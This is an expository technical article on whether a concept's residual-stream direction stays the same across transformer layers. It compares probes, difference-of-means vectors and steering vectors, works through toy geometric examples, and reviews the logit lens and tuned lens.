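# Whether a concept keeps the same residual-stream direction across transformer depth

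## The residual stream, its layers and concept directions

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a vector (a list of numbers) that it revises in a fixed sequence of layers. Many concepts, such as the language of a text, its sentiment, or the truth of a statement, correspond to directions in the space of these vectors. Measuring a vector along such a direction shows whether the concept is present, and pushing the vector along it changes what the model writes. Researchers usually find these directions one layer at a time. The transformer's design neither guarantees nor rules out that a direction found in one layer is still the concept's direction ten or twenty layers later.

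### How a token's vector grows

In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, every token in the vocabulary has a row of 4,096 numbers in a table called the embedding matrix. That row is the token's starting vector, so the word "bank" starts with the same vector in a text about rivers as in one about loans. Each of the model's 32 layers then adds to this vector.

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the two steps that make up a layer. An attention block gathers information from the vectors of the current token and the tokens before it, in proportions that it computes from those vectors, and adds the result to the current token's vector. A feed-forward block then works on this one vector alone. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, multiplies by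 a second matrix and adds the outcome back. With F for the joint output of the two blocks, a layer amounts to

h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

where h(l) is the token's vector on entry to layer l. Each layer has its own F, and through attention F also depends on the vectors of earlier tokens, which the notation leaves out. The important part is the plus sign: the old vector passes through as it is, and the layer only contributes an increment. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, unroll the equation, so that the vector at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything that the layers up to that point have added. This running sum is the residual stream.

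Each block receives a normalised copy of h(l), and normalisation leaves the stream itself unchanged. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds a learned offset. The Llama models use a simpler variant, RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Doubling the length of h(l) therefore barely changes the next block's input, so the block responds almost entirely to the vector's direction. The learned weights differ from layer to layer, so two layers given the same vector could emphasise different coordinates.

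Length matters less directly, because it affects the proportions in which a vector mixes with what later layers add. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) displaced the vectors in the middle layers of Pythia-410M, a 24-layer research model, by equal distances, either rotating or rescaling them. At the smallest displacement, rotation raised the model's prediction error 42.9 times as much as rescaling did. At a larger displacement, rescaling did more harm to subject-verb agreement, lowering accuracy by 20.4 percentage points, compared with 1.6 for rotation. Models with RMSNorm showed a different pattern, so these findings may not carry over to Llama.

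After the last layer, the model applies the unembedding, a fixed matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary. The dot product of the final vector with a column gives that token's score, and the scores become probabilities for the next token. Because the operation is linear, each score is the sum of a contribution from the starting vector and one from every block in the model. But the unembedding receives only the final vector. Training rewards good predictions and doesn't directly require a middle layer to hold information in a form the unembedding could use, as long as later blocks can use it.

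### Three ways to find a concept direction

A concept direction is a unit vector in the residual stream at one layer, used to read or change a concept. To read the concept, one takes the dot product of the direction with an activation, the vector the model produced for some text. To change it, one adds a multiple of the direction to the stream and runs the remaining layers.

The simplest way to find a concept's direction is the difference of means, which subtracts the average activation for texts without the concept from the average for texts with it, then scales the result to length one. A linear probe is a weight vector w and an offset b, fitted so that the score w·h + b predicts a text's label from its activation h. The probe's direction is w scaled to length one. A steering vector is any vector that researchers add to the stream to change what the model does. *Creating Steering Vectors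 via Input Optimisation* (2026) lists several ways to build one, from the difference between a single pair of prompts to the first principal component of many such differences. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), for example, used Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with 5,376 numbers per vector. The researchers took the activation at layer 37 for the prompt "Tell me about" followed by a concept word, subtracted the average over 100 unrelated words, and added four times the difference back at the same layer.

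The recipes can give different directions for the same concept, as an example with four invented two-dimensional activations shows. The concept is "this text is in French", and the texts also vary in formality.

| Text | Activation | Score along (1, 0) | Score along (0.71, −0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, formal | (5, 3) | 5 | 1.41 |
| French, informal | (3, 1) | 3 | 1.41 |
| English, formal | (1, 3) | 1 | −1.41 |
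| English, informal | (−1, 1) | −1 | −1.41 |

The French texts average (4, 2) and the English texts (0, 2). Their difference is (4, 0), which gives the direction (1, 0). Scores along this direction separate the languages, but formality shifts them by two points in either language. A probe can separate the languages better by using the direction (0.71, −0.71), which is at right angles to the shift caused by formality. Formality then no longer affects the score, and the gap between the languages widens from 2 to 2.83. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a probe, tends towards this widest gap on cleanly separable data. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used a similar picture to argue that such a probe can miss the direction along which a model represents truth.

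The ranking is reversed for steering. Adding (4, 0) to the formal English activation (1, 3) gives (5, 3), which is formal French. Adding (2, −2), along the probe's direction, gives (3, 1), which changes the language to French but also makes the text informal. The best directions for reading and writing the same concept in the same layer are therefore 45 degrees apart.

Real models show the same split. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) computed the direction (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δ for a range of values of λ, where Δ is the difference of means, Σ is the covariance of activations within the two classes, and I is the identity matrix. In the toy example, a tiny λ gives the probe's direction, a huge λ gives the difference of means, and λ = 1 gives an intermediate direction, (2, −1). They tested truthfulness and sentiment at ten depths in three models, and compared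 steering effects at an equal amount of disturbance to unrelated text. In 59 of the 60 combinations, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the difference of means than those that worked best for probing. Comparisons between layers therefore have to use the same method at every layer, because a probe from one layer and a difference of means from another would differ even if the concept were represented identically in both.

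### Cosine similarity and its chance level

Cosine similarity, the standard measure of agreement between two directions, is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The two directions in the example have a cosine similarity of 0.71.

Two unrelated vectors can easily have a high cosine in two dimensions, but they almost never do in thousands of dimensions. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) derives this by rotating the axes so that one of the two unit vectors lies along the first axis, which makes the cosine equal to the other vector's first coordinate. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1 and no axis is special, so each square is 1/d on average and a typical coordinate has size 1/√d. At 4,096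 dimensions this is 1/64, or about 0.016, which puts the two vectors less than one degree from perpendicular.

This figure assumes vectors that spread evenly in all directions, which activations do not do. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, calculated that a cosine below −0.1 is a six-standard-deviation event for random vectors of 4,096 dimensions, but only about a three-standard-deviation event for vectors drawn from the actual outputs of a model's layers. The vectors for different concepts in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* had pairwise cosines that averaged 0.032, with a standard deviation of 0.281, about twenty times the chance level for their dimension. A cosine of 0.3 between a concept's directions in two layers would be far above chance but still weak evidence of persistence, because it leaves an angle of 73 degrees and different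 concepts within a single layer reach it fairly often.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The search for concept directions rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent high-level concepts as directions. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguished three claims that go by this name. The first is that a concept occupies a single line in the space, so that the step from "king" to "queen" is parallel to the step from "man" to "woman". The second is that a linear probe can measure the concept, and the third is that adding a steering vector can change it without changing other concepts. They proved that these claims can be unified under suitable definitions, and found a common direction for 26 of 27 concepts in a Llama 2 model; the exception was the relation of a thing to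 its parts. When they added the male-to-female direction to the model's representation of "Long live the", "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word.

The proofs concern the vector that goes into the unembedding. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, point out that they therefore do not cover intermediate layers, where experimenters mostly find the clearest directions. They propose stating the hypothesis for one model, one location, one concept and one set of data at a time. In that form, it could be true at every layer of a model even if the concept's direction were different at each. Linearity itself also has exceptions, since some models arrange the days of the week in a circle.

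### One direction or a new one in every layer

One reason to expect a concept to keep its direction is that each layer adds its output to the residual stream. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021), Elhage, Nanda and colleagues described the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Layers read from it through one linear map and write to it through another, and what a layer writes stays there unless another layer actively deletes it. A layer near the end can therefore use what a layer near the start wrote, without the layers in between having to pass it on. *Talking Heads* reports an example in two language models, where some layers write a feature into a low-dimensional subspace and later layers read it.

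Residual addition also makes comparisons between layers meaningful. Elhage and colleagues note that one could rotate the whole stream, along with every matrix that touches it, without changing the model's behavior. This rotates every layer in the same way, so it preserves the cosines between directions in different layers. One could not rotate a single layer's coordinates this way, because h(l+1) includes h(l) unchanged. Two separate models don't share coordinates like this, and Sadeghi and Becker had to fit a linear map to transfer a direction between them.

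However, the sum does not guarantee that a concept keeps its direction. Write D(l) for the difference of means at layer l before scaling. Since an average of sums is a sum of averages, D at a later layer equals D(l) plus the difference between what the intervening layers added on average for texts with and without the concept. If those average contributions are the same, the direction does not change. If they differ, the direction can turn by any amount, because nothing in the architecture limits the contributions to the old direction.

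There are signs that layers use this freedom. Patrawala and colleagues compared what successive layers add, over about 100,000 tokens, and found that neighbouring layers partly cancel each other in five of seven model families, with an average cosine near −0.2. If the two increments are equally long, the second removes about a fifth of the first. Layers further apart showed no such opposition on average. Marks and Tegmark observed something closer to a change of encoding in Llama 2 13B. They compared statements that a city is in a certain country with the same statements containing "not". The axes that separate true from false in the two sets point in opposite directions in early layers, become perpendicular further on, and align in later layers, so at least one of them must change direction. However, an early axis may not represent truth. It could reflect how closely the model associates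 a city with a country, which "not" does not alter.

A direction written early may be readable at any later layer, or each layer may encode the concept anew, so that a direction works only at the layer it came from. Common practice suits the second case. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026), for instance, describes computing a separate direction for every layer. If the first case holds, one probe could detect deception or a harmful request at all depths of a model, and a steering vector made at layer 14 could be used at layer 20 without new data. If it doesn't, a probe moved to another layer may miss the concept only because its direction has changed, and a moved steering vector may affect something else. The answer also depends on what counts as "the same direction". *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) classifies the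 versions of the hypothesis by which representations they treat as the same.

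## What it means for a direction to stay the same

Suppose a researcher has found the direction for "this text is in French" at layer 10 of a model and wants to know whether it is still the direction for French at layer 20. There are at least four ways to check, and they measure different things, so a direction can pass one and fail another.

### Four tests

The angle test compares a concept's directions at layers 10 and 20, both found with the same method, by taking the cosine between them. A low cosine indicates drift, which here means a change in a concept's direction between layers, whatever its cause. Even at a single layer, two estimates of a direction differ a little because each comes from a limited set of texts. The cosine between two such estimates is the noise ceiling. If it is 0.90 at both layers, a cosine of 0.88 between layers 10 and 20 is little evidence of drift.

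The readout test scores layer 20 activations along the old direction and checks whether French and English texts still get different scores. The threshold usually has to be fitted again. In the earlier toy example, French texts scored 5 and 3 along (1, 0) and English texts scored 1 and −1, so a threshold of 2 separated them. If a later layer adds (4, 0) to every text's activation, the French scores become 9 and 7 and the English scores become 5 and 3. Every text would then be classified as French under the old threshold, but the same direction still separates the languages as well as before with a threshold of 6.

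The effect test adds the same steering vector at layer 20 instead of layer 10 and checks whether the model still switches to French. The vector may need to be scaled up, because residual-stream activations usually have larger norms at later layers.

The shared-map test checks whether many concepts have moved together by looking for one linear transformation that carries all their directions from layer 10 to layer 20. Such a map means little if it was fitted to the same directions it is tested on, because some rotation will take any one direction to any other, and a general linear map in 4,096 dimensions can send 4,096 independent directions anywhere. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, avoided this problem in small 12-layer models by fitting a rotation between neighbouring layers to about 250,000 activations, without using any concept directions. He then applied the rotation to the concept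 directions, which turned them by about 29 degrees per layer. This predicted their directions at the next layer with an R² of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with 0.76 for assuming that they had not moved.

The tests can disagree. If every concept's direction rotated by 90 degrees in the same way, into previously unused dimensions, the cosines would be zero and old probes would fail, but a shared map would fit perfectly. A direction can also have a cosine of 1 with the earlier direction but fail the readout test if later layers add a lot of unrelated variation along it. And a direction can pass the readout test but fail the effect test because the layers that use the concept have already run. For example, if only layer 15 turns "French" into a preference for French words, a push along the direction at layer 20 can't change that preference, even though a probe can still detect the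 concept there.

A probe detects a concept along its reading direction, and adding the concept's writing direction to the activations makes the model express it. These two directions can also change differently between layers. Suppose that a matrix M describes how activations change between two layers. Adding v before the change has the same result as adding Mv after it, so a writing direction v becomes Mv. A reading direction w must become (M⁻¹)ᵀw to give each text the same score as before. The two formulas agree if M is a rotation, but not in general. If M doubles the second of two coordinates, the writing direction (1, 1) becomes (1, 2) and the reading direction (1, 1) becomes (1, 0.5), so directions that were identical at the first layer are 37 degrees apart at the second.

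The model's own layers have separate weights for reading and writing too. Elhage and colleagues multiply a later layer's input weights by an earlier layer's output weights to get "virtual weights", which describe how strongly the later layer reads what the earlier one wrote. The model's use of a concept across layers depends on whether the early writing direction matches the late reading direction, which comparing two probes does not measure.

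### The argument for persistence

The skip connection, which carries h(l) unchanged into h(l+1), is the main reason to expect directions to persist. This argument assumes that each layer only adds to the stream, that adding something new leaves the old component unchanged, and that later layers can still read that component. If all three assumptions hold, a direction written at layer 10 should still carry the concept at layer 20.

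The first premise is true by construction in a standard transformer, but a layer can still remove a component by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this. Some neurons have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions, so they write the negative of what they detect. Some attention heads do something similar with the current token's own vector. One possible reason is that space in the stream is limited. At layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the preceding layers contain about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Neurons and heads that remove information might do so only in certain situations.

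Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured the cosine between each layer's output and the residual stream it was added to, using ten grade-school maths problems in Llama 3.1 70B. A negative cosine suggests that the layer erases something, a positive one that it strengthens what the stream already contains, and one near zero that it writes something new. The cosines were briefly positive near the start, mostly negative for the rest of the first half of the network, and positive from around the middle. This suggests that the first half does a good deal of erasing, which would make persistence less likely there than in the second half. But the measure covers the whole stream, so it can't show whether any particular concept survived. The researchers note that it also misses new features that a layer writes while erasing or strengthening others.

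The second premise, that additions leave the old component unchanged, holds if the additions are at right angles to it. Even then, the old component becomes a smaller part of the total. In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, the length of the residual stream grows by about 4.5 percent per layer between layers 5 and 41, which multiplies it by almost 5. Csordás and colleagues found rapid growth in Llama 3.1 70B as well. Growth may be an easier way to get rid of old information than deletion, because a block receives only a normalised copy of the stream and so cannot easily compute the length of the vector needed to cancel a component exactly. It can write new components slightly larger than the old ones without computing that length.

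Normalisation is also the problem for the third premise. If a component keeps its length while the stream grows fivefold, the normalised copy contains it at a fifth of its original strength. Later layers can make up for this with larger input weights. The architecture does not guarantee that they will, but training will presumably produce such weights where the information is useful.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* raises a further objection for steering. Adding a vector v at one layer changes the input to every later layer, and those layers respond non-linearly, so the final vector is not the original plus v, or even the original plus some simple function of v. The note adds that a network with no skip connections could also be written as a weighted sum of its layers' outputs, with a weight of 1 on the last and 0 on the rest, so the residual stream being a sum can't by itself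 explain why steering works. But it says that additive changes often do carry through in practice, perhaps because skip connections make functions with this property easier to learn.

Later layers can respond strongly to a change in activations. Vardhan and Teja rotated activations at layers 8 to 15 of Pythia-410M, with a displacement of 5 each time. The modified activations were 35.9 away from the originals at layer 15 and 123.8 away at the final layer. If the later layers had not responded to the change, the distance would have stayed at 35.9, so most of the final difference came from their response. The rotations were in random directions, and a steering vector for a real concept could behave better. Still, the effect test needs its own experiment, even when the readout test has succeeded.

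### Addition and replacement

For reading, the skip connection has a simple effect on D(l), the unscaled difference of means introduced earlier:

D(l+1) = D(l) + G(l)

where G(l) is the same difference of means for the layer's output. The equation is exact even though F is non-linear, because G(l) is calculated from the layer's actual outputs. It also shows what happens to the old direction. If u is the unit vector along D at the starting layer, the separation between the classes along u is u·D, and each layer changes it by u·G(l). A layer whose G is at right angles to u leaves this separation exactly as it was, however much it changes the direction of D.

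Drift can therefore come from addition, where layers write new components alongside the old one, or from replacement, where they also remove the old one. Two invented ten-layer examples show how similar these can look.

In the first example, D starts with length 1, and each layer adds a component half as long as the current D, at right angles to everything before it. By Pythagoras's theorem, D grows by a factor of √1.25, or 1.118, per layer. The cosine between D at neighbouring layers is 1/1.118 = 0.894, an angle of 26.6 degrees. Over ten layers the cosine falls to 0.894¹⁰ = 0.328. No layer changes the original component, so the separation along its axis is still 1.00.

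In the second example, each layer turns D by the same 26.6 degrees towards a new dimension and keeps its length at 1. The new D is 0.894 times the previous D plus a component of length 0.447 in the new dimension, so each layer shrinks the existing components by about 11 percent. The cosines are the same as in the first example, but after ten layers the separation along the original axis is only 0.328.

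| Layers passed | Cosine with starting direction (both examples) | Length of D, addition | Old-axis separation, addition | Old-axis separation, replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.000 |
| 1 | 0.894 | 1.12 | 1.00 | 0.894 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.800 |
| 5 | 0.572 | 1.75 | 1.00 | 0.572 |
| 10 | 0.328 | 3.05 | 1.00 | 0.328 |

The replacement example is the addition example with every D scaled to length one. Since cosines ignore length, the cosine between the D vectors of any two layers is the same in both examples, so these cosines cannot distinguish them. This limits what one can conclude from cosines alone, including those that researchers have measured for 17 concepts in 29 models and for 201 mathematical concepts. The unscaled vectors do distinguish the examples, because the cosine between G(l) and D(l) is 0 at every layer in the addition example and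 −0.23 in the replacement example.

Both examples assume that each change can go into a new dimension, which is plausible for ten layers in a space with thousands of dimensions. If the changes stay in one plane instead, they can cancel the old component. Suppose each layer adds (−0.5y, 0.5x) to the vector (x, y). The added vector is again half as long as the current one and at right angles to it, so each layer turns the vector by 26.6 degrees and lengthens it by 11.8 percent. Starting from (1, 0), the next vectors are (1, 0.5), (0.75, 1), (0.25, 1.375) and (−0.44, 1.5). After four layers the first component is negative, so French texts score lower than English ones on the old axis.

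This example also shows how layers that only add can produce a shared rotation, since the same rule turns every vector in the plane by the same angle. Oskin traces the 29-degree turn to this mechanism. He approximated what a layer adds as a matrix A times its input, so the layer as a whole multiplies its input by I + A. If A were symmetric, the layer would stretch the space without rotating it. In the trained models, the antisymmetric part, which produces the rotation in the example, made up about 68 percent of A by his measure, close to the 71 percent expected of a random matrix.

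The activations as a whole changed differently from the concept directions. Between layers 8 and 11, the best single rotation accounted for only 38 percent of the change, and the activation vectors became 1.74 times as long, which a rotation cannot do. The results were similar between layers 1 and 6. These results rule out pure rotation and suggest that the layers added a lot of new content. They do not show whether a given concept's old component survived, because a layer can write new content and remove old content at the same time.

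### Dividing by the spread

An old-axis separation of 1.00 is less reassuring if the stream has become three times as long. Suppose the whole stream in the addition example grows at the same rate as D, by a factor of 3.05 over the ten layers. The separation along the old axis in the normalised copy that the next block receives is then 1/3.05 = 0.328, the same as in the replacement example, so normalisation seems to have removed the difference between the two examples.

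Shrinking all the activations by the same factor does not make the French texts harder to separate from the others, because it also shrinks the variation among the French texts by that factor. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) shows that such rescaling does not change the output of RMSNorm. It should not change a useful measure of separation either. The measure u·D/σ meets this requirement by dividing by σ, the standard deviation of scores along u among texts of the same class.

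If σ is 0.25 at the start, the ratio of separation to spread is 4. If the scores in each class also follow a normal distribution, a threshold halfway between the class means labels about 98 percent of texts correctly. In the addition example, if later layers add no new variation along the old axis, normalisation reduces the separation to 0.328 and the spread to 0.082, so the ratio is still 4 and the probe is as accurate as before. In the replacement example, with the spread still at 0.25, the ratio is 1.31 and accuracy drops to about 74 percent.

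But if later layers in the addition example also add unrelated variation along the old axis, so that the spread there grows by the same factor of 3.05 as the stream, the ratio is 1.31 again. A probe along the old component then does no better than under replacement, even though the component is fully intact. You can't see this from the unscaled separation alone, nor can you tell from cosines alone that the old component survives. The calculation is slightly idealised because normalisation divides each activation by its own length, not by a common factor, but it is a good approximation when the lengths are similar.

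### Whether layers share coordinates

All of this assumes that comparing vectors from different layers makes sense. Rotating the whole stream, as described earlier, leaves the model's output unchanged. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) proves this for models with RMSNorm. There is therefore some truth in the claim that the numbers in an activation have no fixed meaning. One could go further and object that each layer might use its own coordinates, so that a drop in cosine might reflect only a change of axes.

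The proof works because a rotation doesn't change a vector's length, so applying RMSNorm before or after the rotation gives the same result. The learned weight on each coordinate would break this equality, but it can first be multiplied into the next input matrix. Layer normalisation needs one more step because it also subtracts the mean. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this subtraction treats the direction in which all coordinates are equal differently from the others. Ashkboos and colleagues move the subtraction into the neighbouring matrices, which turns the model into an equivalent one with RMSNorm.

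Applying the same rotation at every layer preserves cosines across depth, so the objection to comparing directions across layers holds only if the rotation differs between layers, say Q(l) at layer l and Q(l+1) at the next. The skip connection would then deliver Q(l)h(l) to a layer whose weights require Q(l+1)h(l). Correcting this would mean multiplying the skip path by Q(l+1)Q(l)ᵀ, but a standard transformer has no matrix there to absorb the change. The plain skip connection therefore gives all the layers a common set of axes.

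Ashkboos and colleagues found that activations at different depths were not aligned when they tried to compress models by cutting the directions with the least variance. A single rotation did not expose those directions at every layer, so they used a separate rotation for each block and had to insert an extra matrix into every skip connection. They observed the misalignment in shared coordinates, so it is a real change in where the variance lies. However, it concerns the directions of greatest variance, which need not be the directions of particular concepts.

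Trained models favour some coordinates over others, which the symmetry alone would not predict. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tentatively attribute this to Adam, the standard training algorithm, which scales its updates separately for each coordinate. This concerns how the model is trained. The finished model can still be rotated as a whole without changing the cosines between directions at different layers.

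A model can represent a concept in different directions at different layers, even though the layers share coordinates. Oskin aligned two models trained from different random starting points by their unembeddings, and found that their concept directions were about 90 degrees apart, no closer than unrelated directions. Evidently, training can put a concept in many different directions, and the direction could differ between successive layers. That drift would be a property of the model, not an artifact of the choice of coordinates.

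### Models with several residual streams

Some newer models replace the plain skip connection with hyper-connections, which give each token several parallel streams, typically four, and mix them between layers with a learned matrix H. If the streams are the rows of a matrix X, the skip path carries HX instead of X. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) found in *mHC* that unrestricted mixing could amplify signals by a factor of up to about 3,000 over the depth of a 27-billion-parameter model. They reduced the maximum to about 1.6 by requiring the entries of H to be non-negative and each row and column to sum to 1. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a released series of models with this design.

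The argument from the skip connection fails here for the combined vector of all four streams. Swapping two streams at a single layer and building the swap into H would leave the model's computation unchanged. A concept that moves from stream 1 to stream 2 between layers may therefore not have changed in any meaningful way. Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, note that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not transfer directly. They trained a 781-million-parameter model of this kind, set two of its four streams to zero, and restored one of them. Restoring one stream undid an average of 58 to 84 percent of the damage to the model's predictions, depending on the pair. The streams overlap a good deal, but a direction measured in only one of them could miss part of a concept.

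The escape is only partial, because H mixes whole streams and leaves the coordinates within each stream alone. In the restricted version, each column of H sums to 1, so mixing does not change the average of the four streams. The class difference in that average therefore equals its previous value plus whatever the layer added, as in an ordinary transformer. The mixing may also be slight in practice. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) reports that the learned matrices in several such designs are close to the identity matrix, which does no mixing.

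Attention Residuals replace the usual residual sum with a weighted average. *Depth Memory* (2026) describes each layer's input as an average of the starting vector and all earlier outputs, with weights that depend on the token. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses a variant that groups the layers into blocks. The weights are single numbers, so they do not rotate any component, and the coordinates remain comparable. But an old component no longer has to be present in every later layer's input. It can have almost no weight at layer 20 and regain weight at layer 30, so a probe that fails at one depth may work again at a later one.

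## Reading next-token predictions from intermediate layers: the logit lens and the tuned lens

The unembedding provides a set of directions to track across a model's layers, without labelled texts or training. Each of its columns is the reading direction for one token at the final layer. Applying the same columns to the residual stream at an earlier layer is a readout test for every token in the vocabulary at once.

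### The logit lens

In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist tried this on GPT-2 and named it the logit lens, after the logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Let w(v) be the unembedding column for token v, N the final normalisation, and S(l) the sum of everything that the layers from l onwards add. The model's own score for v is

w(v) · N(h(l) + S(l))

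and the logit lens leaves out the sum:

w(v) · N(h(l))

The result is the prediction the model would make if the remaining layers added nothing.

In GPT-2 XL, these predictions mostly made sense. Very early layers sometimes gave nonsense, later ones gave words of the right part of speech, and by the middle of the network the model's final top choice was usually among the leading candidates. After "model with 175", for example, the lens first showed "million" and later a comma, which was the model's final prediction, although the text continued with "billion". From the first layer on, the predictions looked more like the output than like the token the model had just read. In an addendum, nostalgebraist qualified this last point because the jump away from the input looks far smaller when measured from the input's side.

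A model could perform the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate the stream at the start of each layer, which would preserve all the information and turn the logit lens's output into noise. The skip connection makes this harder to learn than leaving the vector unchanged. nostalgebraist also pointed to weight decay, a standard training penalty on the sum of the squared weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. A change of size 1 made by a single layer has a penalty of 1, while the same change split evenly across ten layers has a total penalty of 0.1.

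The logit lens did worse on several later models. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) reported in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that it failed on GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT 125M. On a sample text, it gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top prediction was often the token the model had just read.

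When a lens returns the input token, it has failed to predict the next one, but this may be a sign that the input token's embedding has persisted in the residual stream. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, saw this in the early layers of Mamba, a language model that has a residual stream but no attention. They traced it to Mamba's use of a single matrix for both embedding and unembedding. A token's embedding then gives that same token a high score, so a lens will show the input as long as the embedding dominates the stream. Sharing the matrix is not enough to produce this pattern, though, because GPT-2 shares it too and a lens rarely shows the input at its early layers.

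Even where the logit lens gives usable words, it assigns too much probability to some of them regardless of the text. Belrose and colleagues averaged each token's probability over a large sample of text, once for the lens and once for the model's final output. They compared the two averages using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of the output's probability to the lens's, weighted by the output's probability. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the divergence was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, so the lens typically gave a token between a sixteenth and a thirty-second of its average probability in the final output. For comparison, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, two models of very different size from the same family, differ by 0.0068 bits.

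In newer models, too, the lens fails to recover the correct next token through much of their depth. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) applied it to Gemma-2-2B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B on prompts with one correct next token, such as "Paris is the capital of". The lens's accuracy was zero for the first 70 to 80 percent of the layers and then rose sharply. This test is stricter than the one for GPT-2, where a sensible wrong guess counted in the lens's favour. Even so, GPT-2's smooth progress towards an answer does not seem typical.

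The logit lens may fail to show a concept at an intermediate layer even if the concept's direction is the same there as at the final layer. Suppose that at layer 10 the lens gives "the" a score of 5 in every text, and gives "Paris" a score of 3 in texts about France and 0 in others. If later layers add 4 to the score of "Paris" in every text, the model will predict "Paris" only in the texts about France. At layer 10 the lens ranks "the" first in every text, although the final direction for "Paris" already separates the texts. This is the shifted-threshold problem again, but the logit lens has no threshold to refit.

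### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues made two changes to the logit lens. They first replaced the missing sum S(l) with a constant vector b(l), learned separately for each layer, which takes care of shifts like the one in the example. They then multiplied the activation by a learned square matrix A(l), so that the score of token v becomes

w(v) · N(A(l)h(l) + b(l))

They call the matrix and offset together a translator. The unembedding stays as it is.

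Training adjusted each translator's A(l) and b(l) to minimise the KL divergence between the frozen model's final prediction and the lens's prediction from layer l at each token of text. Since the target is the model's prediction and not the true next word, predicting that word better than the model does would not lower a translator's loss. Each translator started as the identity transformation, which makes the lens identical to the logit lens, and was trained for 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

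The matrix also provides a concept direction for every token at layer l. Leaving normalisation aside,

w(v) · (A(l)h(l) + b(l)) = (A(l)ᵀw(v)) · h(l) + w(v) · b(l)

so A(l)ᵀw(v) is the reading direction for token v at layer l, and the last term is its threshold. If A(l) is the identity, every token has the same reading direction at layer l as at the end. If A(l) is a rotation, all the directions have turned together. A tuned lens is therefore a shared map in the sense of the fourth test, running from one layer to the output.

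In models with up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens gave predictions that were closer to the final output than the logit lens's at all depths and had much less bias. It also gave readable predictions for GPT-Neo and BLOOM. Paulo and colleagues later found the same advantage in Mamba and RWKV, neither of which uses standard attention. A single linear map per layer can therefore recover much of the final prediction from activations that look meaningless when decoded with the unembedding alone.

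### Drift in Pythia 12B

Belrose and colleagues attributed the need for a matrix to what they called representational drift. Their main evidence comes from Pythia 12B and does not depend on the lens. For each layer, they computed the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much each coordinate varies and how each pair varies together. They then flattened the matrices into vectors and compared layers using the cosine between them, so that growth in the residual stream's norm would not affect the result.

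With two outlier coordinates removed, the similarity between layers' covariances declined smoothly as the distance between layers grew. The two coordinates appear at layer 4, with variance so large that they dominate the comparison. Because the cosine multiplies variances, a coordinate with 100 times the usual variance in both layers counts 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one, and two of them outweigh several thousand others. When they are included, layers that share them look almost identical, and a layer with them looks unrelated to a layer without them. The logit lens reads every layer as if it used the last layer's format, but in the models studied, the covariance often changed sharply at that layer.

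However, covariance similarity can fall without any direction rotating. For example, suppose an early layer's activations vary only along the first of two coordinates, with variance 1. If later layers leave that coordinate alone and add independent variation along the second, with variance 9, the cosine between the two covariance matrices drops to 0.11, even though everything readable along the first coordinate is still there. Covariance similarity therefore cannot show whether later layers added to the earlier content or replaced it, for the same reason that the cosine between two concept directions cannot.

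Belrose and colleagues tested this more directly by applying each layer's translator to the activations of other layers. They call the increase in prediction error, compared with the translator's error on its own layer, the transfer penalty. Across all pairs of layers in Pythia 12B, the penalties were mostly low, especially between neighbouring layers. They were larger where covariance similarity was lower, with a Spearman rank correlation of −0.78 (−1 would mean exactly opposite rankings). Part of this correlation may reflect distance, since layers that are far apart tend to have both less similar covariances and higher penalties.

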